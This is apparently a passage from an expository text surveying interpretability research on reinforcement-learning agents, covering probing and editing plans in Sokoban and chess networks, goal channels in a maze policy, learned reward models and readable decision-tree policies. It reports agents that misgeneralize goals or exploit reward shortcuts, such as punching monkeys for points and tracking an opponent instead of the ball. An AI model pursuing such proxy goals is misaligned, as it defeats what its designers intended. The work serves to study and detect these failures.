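MuZero and Thinker are explicit planners, because their designers gave them a world model. DRC behaves as if it plans, although it has no separate world model or search procedure, and Chung and colleagues call this implicit planning. For example, DRC solves more levels when given extra time to compute before its first move. They class IMPALA as a non-planning agent, because agents of its type have no world model and usually do badly at puzzles like this one.

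### Predicting the next five moves

The predictor had to name the agent's next five moves, and one wrong move counted as a failure. Trained on 50,000 recorded moves, it got all five of MuZero's moves right 40% of the time when it saw only the board and the latest move, and 87% of the time when it also saw MuZero's plan. If mistakes were independent across moves, these rates would correspond to getting 83% and 97% of single moves right.

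Thinker's plans improved predictions about as much. The improvement is not very surprising, since explicit planners mostly do what they have planned. MuZero may still depart from its plan, because it searches again before every move.

DRC's inner state improved the predictions moderately. In a slide summary, Chung and colleagues describe the improvement for IMPALA as minimal. They could not tell why the predictions improved. The activations might contain a plan, or they might only describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw image.

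### Simulating the agent

Chung and colleagues also tried simulation for DRC and IMPALA. Alongside each agent, they trained a world model that the agent never used, and they ran the agent's policy in this model for five steps. The predictor then received the simulated run instead of the agent's inner state.

Simulation predicted the actions of DRC and IMPALA even better than plans had predicted those of MuZero and Thinker. The method worked well in Sokoban because the game's rules involve no chance and the learned world model was nearly perfect. The agents always took their most probable move, so one simulated run was enough.

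Chung and colleagues then made the world model worse in one of three ways: shrinking it, making the agent's moves fail at random a quarter of the time, or displaying the agent up to one square from its real position. In the shrunken model's predictions, the agent pushed a box through a wall. With random failures, the agent gradually faded from the predicted images, and with a false position it vanished.

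A poor world model generally made predictions of the next five moves less accurate, but the loss was smaller when the predictions came from an explicit plan than from simulation. An agent can still make a usable plan with a poor world model, because it mainly needs to know which moves lead to reward. In simulation, the agent reacts to predicted images, and if those images are impossible, it may do things it would never do in the real game. Reading plans is therefore more dependable unless an accurate world model is available, in which case simulation is better.

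### A square that does not affect the reward

In a second task, Chung and colleagues painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and asked the predictor whether the agent would stand on that square within five steps. They scored the answers by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if the predictor catches most of the visits and raises few false alarms.

The plans of MuZero and Thinker helped considerably with this task, but the inner states of DRC and IMPALA did not help. Chung and colleagues think this is because the blue square did not affect the reward, so these agents could ignore it. The researchers had given the explicit planners an advantage by adding a penalty, when training their world models, for any difference between the predicted image and the real one. This forced the models to keep track of everything on the board, including the blue square.

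A further experiment supports this explanation. When Chung and colleagues gave the predictor activations from all three blocks of IMPALA's network instead of only the last, its predictions about the blue square improved slightly. The earlier blocks probably encoded information about the square that the last block no longer encoded.

Probing an agent's network can miss side effects. Suppose a delivery robot earns reward only for fast deliveries, and its shortest route crosses a flower bed that doesn't slow it down. The robot will trample the flowers on every trip, but training doesn't reward its network for distinguishing them from grass, so a probe for flowers might find nothing in the late layers. A search for a harmful goal would also find nothing, because the robot has no goal that concerns flowers.

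An observer could still foresee the damage by reading the robot's route and comparing it with a map that shows the flower bed. The predictor in Chung and colleagues' experiment had such a map, since it could see the blue square on the board. In principle, it only had to work out the agent's route and check whether the route crossed the square. The agents' neglect of the blue square therefore can't fully explain the null result. Either the agents' inner states contained too little information about the route, or the predictor failed to combine the route with the map.

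Even when it works, this method covers only side effects that the observer has thought of and can see on the map. A world model that predicts everything could reveal other side effects, but only if it is large enough. In Chung and colleagues' shrunken model, for example, the blue square disappeared from the predicted images.

### Plans in a network without a planner

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside a DRC agent trained ten times as long as the one in the prediction experiments. DRC's memory has three layers, each laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The agent updates all three layers in three rounds, called ticks, before each move.

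Bush and colleagues guessed that a Sokoban plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction in which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The answer for each is up, down, left, right or never. For each fact, they trained a probe that computes five weighted sums of a square's 32 numbers, one per answer, and picks the answer with the highest sum. Each probe has only 160 weights, so it can hardly compute a plan by itself.

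The probes did well, with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93 in the second layer for the four directions in which boxes would move, and 0.80 to 0.84 in the third layer for the agent's own movements. A probe given only the raw contents of the same square scored no higher than 0.31 for any direction, and one also given the eight surrounding squares scored no higher than 0.43.

Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict only whether the agent would ever step on a given square again, and these did slightly better. So this DRC agent's memory contains its route, square by square, whether or not a square matters for reward. If the less-trained agent's memory did too, the null result for the blue square was partly a failure of the predictor.

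Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result, so correct predictions from the probes are not enough to show planning. They drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board and watched the arrows change from tick to tick. Chains of arrows grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. In one level, the arrows at first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the way to another box. A few ticks later, they led it around by a longer route.

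The arrows also became more accurate when the agent had to wait before moving. In one set of levels, a box stood beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing it straight onto that target would seal off another box at the far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without any delay when the corridor was two squares long, but it needed three extra steps of thinking time to reach that rate when the corridor was fourteen squares long. One would expect this if the plan has to grow backward from the far end before the agent can discover the problem.

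The agent planned even when the researchers had removed it from the board. Nothing could move, but arrows still appeared and connected boxes to targets, though in some cases they later faded.

### Changing the plan

To find out whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. Each probe has a list of 32 weights for each answer, *w*, and they added this list to the 32 numbers that the agent stored for a square, *g*:

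g′ = g + w

Adding the weights for "never" should make the agent plan to avoid the square, and adding those for "left" should make it plan to move left there.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or long route. Without edits, the agent chose the short route. The researchers wrote "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

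| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the agent the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same, using random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Send a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same, using random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The evidence is weakest for boxes in the first layer, where random edits of the same size sometimes worked too. In the third layer, the agent almost certainly acts on what the probes read. Edits could also improve its play. The agent solved none of another 200 corridor levels without extra thinking time, but it solved many of them when the researchers added the part of the plan it had not yet had time to work out.

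A successful edit changed the agent's route, but the agent still put every box on a target. The researchers had therefore found where the agent stores its plan, but they had not found its goal or edited whatever makes it bring boxes to targets.

Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in an agent with a residual network, the broad type of network that IMPALA used in the prediction experiments. The label "non-planning" may therefore be wrong for some such agents, because it describes how an agent is designed, and training can add abilities that the designers did not build in.

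### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then studied how a DRC network's weights produce such plans. Their network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 held parts of a plan. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box to the right from that square. When they erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3%.

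The network builds its plan in several steps:

- It marks the squares next to boxes, targets and the agent as possible starts or ends of a path.
- At each update, some of its weights copy a mark to the neighboring square, so that paths grow forward from boxes and backward from targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue.
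- A wall produces a negative number, which travels back along the path and erases it. Another path can then grow in its place.
- Where two paths compete for the same box, each suppresses the other, and the one with the larger numbers survives.

The copying weights encode where each move leads, which is part of a world model. Nobody designed the network to have a world model, but this result fits the theorem that sufficiently capable agents must encode one. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and weights in four more networks trained from different random starting values. They also used their explanation to extend the original network's abilities. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger boards its paths faded before they met. Strengthening the weights that carry paths forward let it solve a 40 × 40 level.

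Their explanation also exposed a weakness of probes. For each of 10,000 recorded moves, they edited the agent's plan to try to make it move differently. Edits based on probes for box movements succeeded 82.5% of the time, and direct edits to the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 20.7% and 53.2%. The probes had given weight to some channels that only correlate with the plan. This doesn't hurt predictions in familiar levels, but such a probe could fail in levels where those channels no longer correlate with the plan.

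The explanation is incomplete because Taufeeque and colleagues cannot say when the network switches from one box to another. Moving an obstacle slightly, or the agent by one square, sometimes changes, for no apparent reason, which plan the network chooses.

### A preference for short paths

The training reward in Sokoban includes a penalty of 0.1 for every step, which favors short paths, and DRC normally takes them. Taufeeque and colleagues found nothing in the plan channels that measures length. Paths grow from both ends, so the ends of a short path meet sooner, and the first complete path suppresses the others. An observer who saw only the agent's moves would naturally conclude that it chooses paths by their length.

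They tested this in a level where a box could reach its target by a path of 13 squares or one of 7. They wrote both paths into the network's memory, leaving two squares out of each. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which happened to finish with larger numbers. When they left three squares out of the long path and two out of the short one, it chose the short one.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, and that its objective differs slightly from the training reward. The evidence for an internal search is strong, but it is less clear that "take whichever path is completed first" counts as an objective. It could equally be a shortcut in a search that serves the training objective well enough. They demonstrated this behavior in only one level, with a memory that the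 network would probably never have produced on its own. Still, the result shows how reading a mechanism can correct a conclusion drawn from behavior. Watching the agent in ordinary levels would suggest a preference for short paths, for the same reason that watching the corridor agent in training suggests a preference for coins.

### Looking ahead in chess

Sokoban networks are small, and researchers chose them because they seemed to plan. Leela Chess Zero, by contrast, is a chess engine built to win games. It normally combines a network with a separate search program, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network processes a position once and outputs a move, so any look-ahead has to happen inside the network.

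Jenner and colleagues used chess puzzles with one winning line, made up of the player's move, the opponent's reply, the player's second move and sometimes more. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. They replaced the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position, and measured how much less likely the correct first move became. Replacing the activations for the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect. In one middle layer, the average effect was equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. A probe could identify this square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

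The high accuracy depends on which puzzles Jenner and colleagues used. They started with 900,000 and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In these positions, looking ahead is most likely to be necessary, and Leela is known to play the winning line. They do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the player's third and fourth moves as well, though the fourth was hard to decode. The type of position strongly affected how far ahead the network looked and which of its parts were involved. Cruz also found that the network considers more than one line. Disturbing the squares that belonged to one line often made it choose the other. A line that an observer decodes may therefore be one the network will not play.

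### Plans that the network does not follow

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek show that this happens even when the rejected line wins. They worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer chose the winning move but the final layer chose another. In 87% of these "forgotten" puzzles, the winning line sacrificed material, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

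The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. Probes could decode the player's second move from the activations with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. The network also has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the network chose. An observer who relied on the plan or the estimate would have confidently predicted the wrong move.

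Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgotten puzzles to a learned habit of playing safe. The later layers increasingly favor moves that reduce the opponent's threats. When they pushed the activations in the opposite direction, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This supports their explanation but doesn't settle it. In a broader set of puzzles, the same change also led the network to solve about a third of those that no layer had solved, and to fail some it had been getting right. The change may just make the network more aggressive, which helps in puzzles full of sacrifices.

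Leela's network learns to imitate the results of a search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move 93% of the weight on average, so the training objective did not cause the network's mistakes. Caution presumably works well in most of the games the network learned from, and it carried over to unusual positions where it loses. The same thing could happen in language models, from which researchers have also decoded plans. Before relying on a decoded plan, an observer has to check how often the agent carries it out, in unusual situations as well as ordinary ones.

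### One route, several goals

When a Sokoban plan is accurate and the agent follows it, an observer learns which box will go where and by what route. The researchers could read this much because they already knew a plan would be made of the game's squares and pushes, and they looked for those. Nobody has a similar list of elements for a car in traffic. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

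Different goals can also produce the same route. Suppose a row of six squares has a wall at each end, with the agent in square 2, a box in square 3, and the target at square 6. The probes show that the agent will push the box right three times, leaving the box in square 6 and the agent in square 5. An agent would make this plan if it wanted the box on the target, if it wanted the box against the right-hand wall, or if it wanted to stand in square 5 and the box was in its way.

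| Change to the row | Wants the box on the target | Wants the box against the wall | Wants to stand in square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | pushes three times | pushes three times | pushes three times |
| Target moves to square 5 | pushes twice | pushes three times | pushes three times |
| Row gains a seventh square | pushes three times | pushes four times | pushes three times |
| Box disappears | stays still | stays still | walks to square 5 |

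Reading plans makes such tests easier to run, because the observer can show the agent each altered row and read the plan without letting it move. The results so far suggest that DRC aims for the target, since its planned paths grow backward from target squares in every kind of level that Bush and colleagues tried, including levels with extra boxes and targets.

But an agent might also want the box on the target as a step towards something later, such as getting to the next level. It would make the same plan as the first agent in all four rows, because that later goal comes after the plan ends.

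## Experiments that look for a goal inside a network

Bush and colleagues could change a Sokoban agent's route, but they did not find what makes it bring boxes to targets. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for something closer to a goal in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They studied one of the mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze. In training, the cheese could be in any open square of a five-by-five region, so a mouse that just went to the corner would often have missed it. When the cheese is outside that region, this mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

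### Predicting which way the mouse will go

The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner start out the same and then split at a square that Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the mouse in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these.

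They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns several measurements into a probability, to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. It used three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the three distances was large. The formula correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 82.4% of mazes not used to fit it. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese would be right in 71.4%, so the formula eliminates a little over a third of the errors.

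Mini and colleagues conclude that the mouse has several goals and that the layout of the maze determines which one it pursues. The number of steps to the cheese alone predicted the mouse's choice with 75.4% accuracy, while the number of steps to the corner alone did no better than always guessing "cheese". This is evidence against a simpler explanation, in which the mouse has a single goal that includes both the cheese and the corner and goes to whichever is fewer steps away. If that were the case, both distances should matter equally.

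The effect of straight-line distance to the cheese also fits this explanation poorly, because an agent that discounts future rewards should care only about the number of steps, but this evidence is weaker. Leaving that distance out lowers the accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. When Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on 13 mice trained with different cheese regions, the effect of the distance vanished in three and reversed in one.

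### Channels that track the cheese

The mouse's network processes an image of the maze in 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position and so roughly preserve the maze's layout. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, or 32,768 activations in total. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and found 11 channels with high activations at the cheese's position, wherever they put the cheese.

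To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers ran it on one maze while replacing the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of them when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mainly the cheese's position, but also something else.

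A second test gave less clear results. Mini and colleagues measured the average change in the mouse's move probabilities across all open squares in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The first number should be close to zero if the channels carry only the cheese's position, but it is more than two thirds of the second. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than they expected. They point out that the average doesn't distinguish many tiny changes from a few changes that send the mouse a different way, which may be why the two tests disagree.

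### Redirecting the mouse

Mini and colleagues next tried to steer the mouse. They set a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to a high value and left the other 32,767 activations alone. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Sometimes the edit failed to redirect it, especially if the chosen spot was far from its usual route to the corner.

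To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and targeted each square of the maze in turn. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the *t* moves on the direct route:

(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₜ)^(1/t)

In 13 × 13 mazes, editing one activation in channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing one activation in each of the 11 channels gave 0.695. Even a mouse that makes each correct move with probability 0.695 has only a 2.6% chance of walking a ten-step route without a pause or detour.

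Moving the real cheese to the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also register the cheese in ways that Mini and colleagues did not find.

### Whether the edits change a belief or a desire

Researchers also use edits like these to look for world models. Richens and colleagues describe the test as whether the policy changes as if the world had changed. The edits to channel 55 pass this test, since the mouse goes where the cheese would be if the edited channel were correct. The edits may therefore have given the mouse a false belief about where the cheese is without affecting its desire for cheese.

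Another experiment by Mini and colleagues supports this interpretation. They recorded the network's activations in a maze with cheese and subtracted its activations in the same maze without cheese to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector from the activations while the mouse ran made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, and usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more.

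If the cheese vector represented a desire, subtracting it should weaken the mouse's pursuit of cheese anywhere in the maze, and adding it should strengthen that pursuit. Both results make sense if the vector instead represents the information that cheese is in a certain place, because subtracting it then hides only cheese near that place, and adding it provides information the network already has.

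Mini and colleagues nevertheless call the 11 channels goal representations. One defense is that a small network need not have a separate part for desires. On this view, the mouse's desire for cheese is just the machinery that draws it to the place marked in channel 55, and the channel is part of that machinery. This seems fair for a mouse that uses the cheese's position for only one purpose. But an agent trained to avoid cheese would also need to track it, so finding such channels in an unfamiliar network would not show whether the agent sought or avoided cheese. The edits show that the mouse was seeking it, because the mouse walked toward the marked place. They also show that it was not seeking only the corner, since such a mouse would have ignored them.

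Mini and colleagues made a similar vector for the corner by comparing mazes where the mouse could reach the top right with mazes where it could not. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. They could steer the mouse with these vectors but could not strengthen or weaken each goal at will.

### Registering a target without pursuing it

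Knowing exactly how the network tracks cheese would not be enough to predict when the mouse will go to it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) studied a maze network from the same family using saliency maps, which show how much each part of an image affects a network's output. In one maze, the area near the cheese strongly affected the output, yet the mouse moved in the opposite direction, toward the corner.

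To test whether the mouse was using the corner as a first stop on the way to the cheese, Trim and Grayston started it in the corner. It had about a 51% probability of moving down and less than a 10% probability of moving left, toward the cheese. This counts against their idea, though they tested it in only one maze.

The forum post *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the last convolutional layer of the network that Mini and colleagues studied. Its author compared mazes that differed by a single wall, which changed the direction the mouse had to go to reach the cheese, and found channels that seemed to indicate that direction. One of them, channel 73, was highly active when the mouse needed to go right. The table shows what happened at decision squares where this channel was highly active.

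| What the mouse did | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Went right, toward the cheese | 98% | 33% |
| Went right, toward the corner and away from the cheese | 0% | 65% |
| Did not go right | 2% | 2% |

A researcher who saw only mazes like those in training would naturally label this channel "the cheese is to the right". The label would be wrong in most of the other mazes, although the mouse still goes right 98% of the time. This contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because decision squares are closer to the cheese in mazes like those in training, and the author did not correct for this.

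Channel 121 does the same for "up". Setting it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. This confirms that the channel pushes the mouse upward, but not that it encodes a goal of reaching the top right corner. The mouse rarely needs to go up in these mazes, so removing any upward push would help.

The author suggests that many parts of the network each favor a particular move and that the final layers add up their contributions. If that is right, no single activation represents how strongly the network favors moving toward the cheese. To predict the mouse's choice, an observer would need to know why some parts favor moving toward the corner, and the post leaves this open.

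An observer can also measure the strength of a goal from an agent's behavior. Brown and Young's scores for objects do this, but they are based on averages over many mazes, which would hide most of the effect of distance. An agent with consistent preferences on average can therefore still choose differently from one maze to the next, as the mouse does. Brown and Young did not look for these scores inside their networks, so it is unknown whether any activations correspond to them.

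### Goal representations in other agents

Mini and colleagues examined only one network, but later research suggests that their main finding was not unique to it. In the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, eight channels mostly record where the targets are, though some also record boxes or the agent. The researchers traced this information through the weights that build the plan, where it also stops paths from growing past the targets. This extends the maze result by showing how a network turns a target's position into a plan, which Mini and colleagues could not show.

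Taufeeque and colleagues also suggest that the numbers along a path work somewhat like a biased estimate of its value. When two paths are equally good, the weights favor some directions over others. So an observer who knew every target would still need to know these biases to predict the route.

Their edits show why successful control is a poor test of whether researchers have found a goal. The agent's next move was the easiest thing to control, even though it reveals the least about what the agent is trying to achieve. Edits to the channels that hold the next move changed the agent's action as intended in up to 99.7% of cases, compared with 86.3% for the channels that hold the plan for the boxes.

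Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied an agent whose designers give it a goal state but no reward. The agent learns a list of numbers ψ(s) for each state, so that states which tend to follow one another get similar lists. They prove that, if training makes the agent's representation of each action match the average list of the states that follow it, the agent in effect maximizes

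E[ Σ γᵗ ψ(sₜ) · ψ(g) ]

Here *g* is the goal and ψ(sₜ) · ψ(g) measures how similar the state at step *t* is to it, with a maximum of 1. The agent therefore prefers states that resemble the goal in its own representation, even if they are far from it. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an episode passes through three states. A route with similarities of 0.1, 0.1 and 1 reaches the goal and has a value of 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.81 = 1.0. The agent prefers a route with a similarity of 0.8 at every step, which has a value of 2.17 but never reaches the goal.

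Bastankhah and colleagues confirmed in experiments that the agent seeks regions similar to the goal even when they are far from it, and avoids dissimilar regions even when they are close. Training corrects this mistake. Each time the agent searches a region without finding the goal, that region becomes less similar to the goal, and once the agent reaches the goal, the states along the route it took become more similar to the goal.

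This result extends the maze study in one respect, by letting an observer calculate how strongly the agent is drawn to each state. The observer can do this largely because the designers supplied the goal and built the agent around it, which nobody did for the mouse. Like the mistaken coin-seeker in the corridor, this agent can pursue the right goal and still head for the wrong place.

### Reading a learned reward function

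Developers who cannot write down a reward function often train a separate network, called a reward model, to supply one. Researchers have to search a policy's activations for a goal, but they can study a reward model more directly because it outputs a score for each outcome.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, argue that such a network may also be easier to understand than a policy, because an objective is often simpler than the means of achieving it. They expect this gap to widen because policies will become more complicated as agents improve, while human objectives will stay about the same.

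In Michaud and colleagues' first experiment, an agent had to reach a goal block at one of two corners of a small grid. The correct reward was 1 when the agent covered the block and 0 otherwise. They trained a reward model directly on correct rewards, which should be easier than learning rewards from people. A saliency map showed that the model's output depended mainly on the image after each move, although the correct rule also depends on the image before the move. They guessed that the model had learned a different rule, which gives 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 otherwise. The two rules agree in training because the agent hides the block by standing on it.

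They tested this guess with images that could not occur in training. When they erased the block, the model gave a reward of nearly 1 although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second block and the agent covered one of the two, the reward was nearly 0.

Yet an agent trained with this faulty reward in a grid with two blocks did almost as well as one trained with the correct reward. The model's output was slightly negative when both blocks were visible and about 0 when the agent covered one, so covering a block was still the best thing to do. In Abel and Ho's terms, the reward had the wrong form but nearly the right meaning in that grid. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, because the agent would be rewarded for going to that object.

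The reward model used another shortcut in the video game Seaquest, where it relied mostly on the score display. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, so the model relied on the ball instead. Removing the score from Seaquest made the model's rewards much noisier, but an agent trained on them still earned 540 points, compared with 712 when the score was visible.

These results show why methods for reading policies can't simply be reused on reward models. Changing a policy's output changes the agent's behavior. Rescaling a reward model's outputs doesn't change which behavior is best, but a tiny change that reverses the order of the two best states can change it completely. Michaud and colleagues found saliency maps useful for suggesting what a reward model depends on, but poor at predicting whether it would train a good agent in a new environment, because the maps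 don't distinguish between these kinds of change.

Even a perfect reward model would not show what goal an agent trained on it pursues. The maze mouse earned reward only for reaching the cheese, but it learned to go to the corner.

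## Readable policies and human readers

Researchers search neural networks for goals because nobody can read a network's policy directly. They can instead train an agent whose policy a person can read from start to finish, such as a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the situation. A reader can then look for a wrong rule before the agent encounters a situation where it fails.

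### Training a tree by reinforcement learning

Decision trees are hard to train directly with reinforcement learning, which improves a policy in many small steps. A slight change to one of a tree's questions usually has no effect on the agent's actions, but occasionally changes them completely. Many researchers therefore train a neural network and then fit a tree to its recorded actions. The tree only imitates the network, so someone reading it may be studying a different policy from the one that was trained.

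Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, present a method called SYMPOL that trains the tree itself. Each question compares one feature of the situation, *x*, with a threshold, *t*:

answer = round( 1 / (1 + e^−(x − t)) )

An answer of 1 means yes and 0 means no. If *x* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.5, the value before rounding is 0.57, so the answer is 1. Moving *t* slightly would leave the answer at 1, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to move the threshold. SYMPOL therefore rounds when the agent acts, but calculates the update as if there were no rounding. The unrounded value here changes at a rate of about 0.24 per unit of *x* − *t*, which is enough to guide training. SYMPOL learns which feature each question should use in a similar way.

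A new question near the top of a tree can change every decision below it. To keep training stable, SYMPOL gradually collects more experience between updates, ending with 128 times as much as at the start. The critic is still an ordinary neural network, but it only estimates future reward, so it doesn't make the policy harder to read.

### A tree that follows the wall

Marton and colleagues trained one tree on DistShift, a small room containing lava and a goal square. The agent saw only nearby squares, up to two ahead. The goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent reliably reached the goal, but its tree showed that it had learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall.

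A simplified tree with the same fault needs only three rules, of which the agent uses the first that applies:

- If the square ahead is a wall, turn left.
- If the square ahead is lava, turn right.
- Otherwise, move forward.

Suppose the agent starts in the top left corner, facing right, with lava along the top wall between it and the goal. It walks up to the lava, turns right, goes down to the bottom wall, follows that wall to the right, and then goes up to the goal. It succeeds every time, although no rule mentions the goal. A reader who knows what the agent is for can spot this omission immediately and work out where the agent will fail. If lava blocks the way along the bottom wall, the agent turns right to face the wall, turns left to face the lava again, and repeats this forever.

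The real agent also got stuck at lava when Marton and colleagues moved the lava and the goal. In one room shown in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, it walked straight past the goal before getting stuck. They then retrained it in rooms where both positions varied, and the new tree solved such rooms. Its rules are below, and again the first one that applies decides the action.

| | Situation | Action |
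|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal on the left | turn left |
| 2 | Goal on the right | turn right |
| 3 | Wall two squares ahead, goal diagonally ahead on the right, lava on the right | turn left |
| 4 | Wall two squares ahead, goal diagonally ahead on the right | move forward |
| 5 | Wall two squares ahead, goal directly ahead | move forward |
| 6 | Wall two squares ahead | turn left |
| 7 | Lava directly ahead | turn right |
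| 8 | Anything else | move forward |

Marton and colleagues say this agent learned to avoid lava and walk into the goal. That is mostly right, but the policy in the table still has two faults. Rule 4 moves the agent forward without checking whether the square ahead is lava. Rules 6 and 8 make an agent in open space circle the room one square in from the wall, so it could circle forever without reaching a goal in the middle of a large room. Perhaps neither situation came up in the rooms they used.

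A reader can spot such faults in the tree without a new test, but only if they know the intended goal. The wall-following tree would be fine for a robot meant to patrol the walls. Similarly, a readable version of the CoinRun agent would contain little about the coin, which is a fault only because the designers wanted the agent to get the coin. Designers who can write their goal as a reward function can also score the tree directly in any room they can describe.

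Marton and colleagues had reason to suspect this kind of failure, because DistShift was designed to test for it. They did not ask other people to read the tree, so the case study does not show how often an unprepared reader would notice the problem.

### A Pong agent that relies on its opponent

A tree is readable only if its questions are about things people understand. A question about the brightness of one pixel would explain very little. To avoid this, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give their agents a list of objects and their properties. The agents calculate relations, such as the distance between two objects, and choose actions using only these concepts. A small network learns to make the choices, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree that plays the game.

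In the game Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The tree showed that the agent mostly ignored the ball and based its moves on the vertical distance between its paddle and its opponent's. This worked because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a short delay, so the heights of the ball and that paddle have a correlation above 0.99.

To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play, as did the scores of ordinary networks trained on the same game. Saliency maps of those networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested the networks were playing for sensible reasons. Researchers often trust such maps without checking them. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) surveyed 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps and found that only three came with further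 experimental evidence.

Deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining fixed the problem. The new agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

Delfosse and colleagues call this a misaligned goal, but the tree doesn't establish that. An agent that wants to return the ball and uses the opponent to locate it could have exactly the same tree as one that wants to line up with the opponent, and both would fail if the opponent were hidden. The agents also lost their skill in this test, so it is not a clear case of goal misgeneralization.

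In another game, Kangaroo, the problem was the reward. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so the agents learned to do that. This policy is consistent with the training reward, and a reader would need the game's manual to know that the designers wanted something else. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the joey, their agents completed the level.

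### Readability in harder tasks

Marton and colleagues compared their trees with ordinary networks on five control tasks. The table also includes trees with up to eight levels of questions, fitted to a network's actions. Higher scores are better, and a tree's size is its total number of questions and final actions.

| Task | Network's score | SYMPOL's score | SYMPOL's size | Fitted tree's score | Fitted tree's size |
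|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 | 500 | 39 | 476 | 315 |
| MountainCar (driving up a hill) | 95 | 94 | 23 | 96 | 312 |
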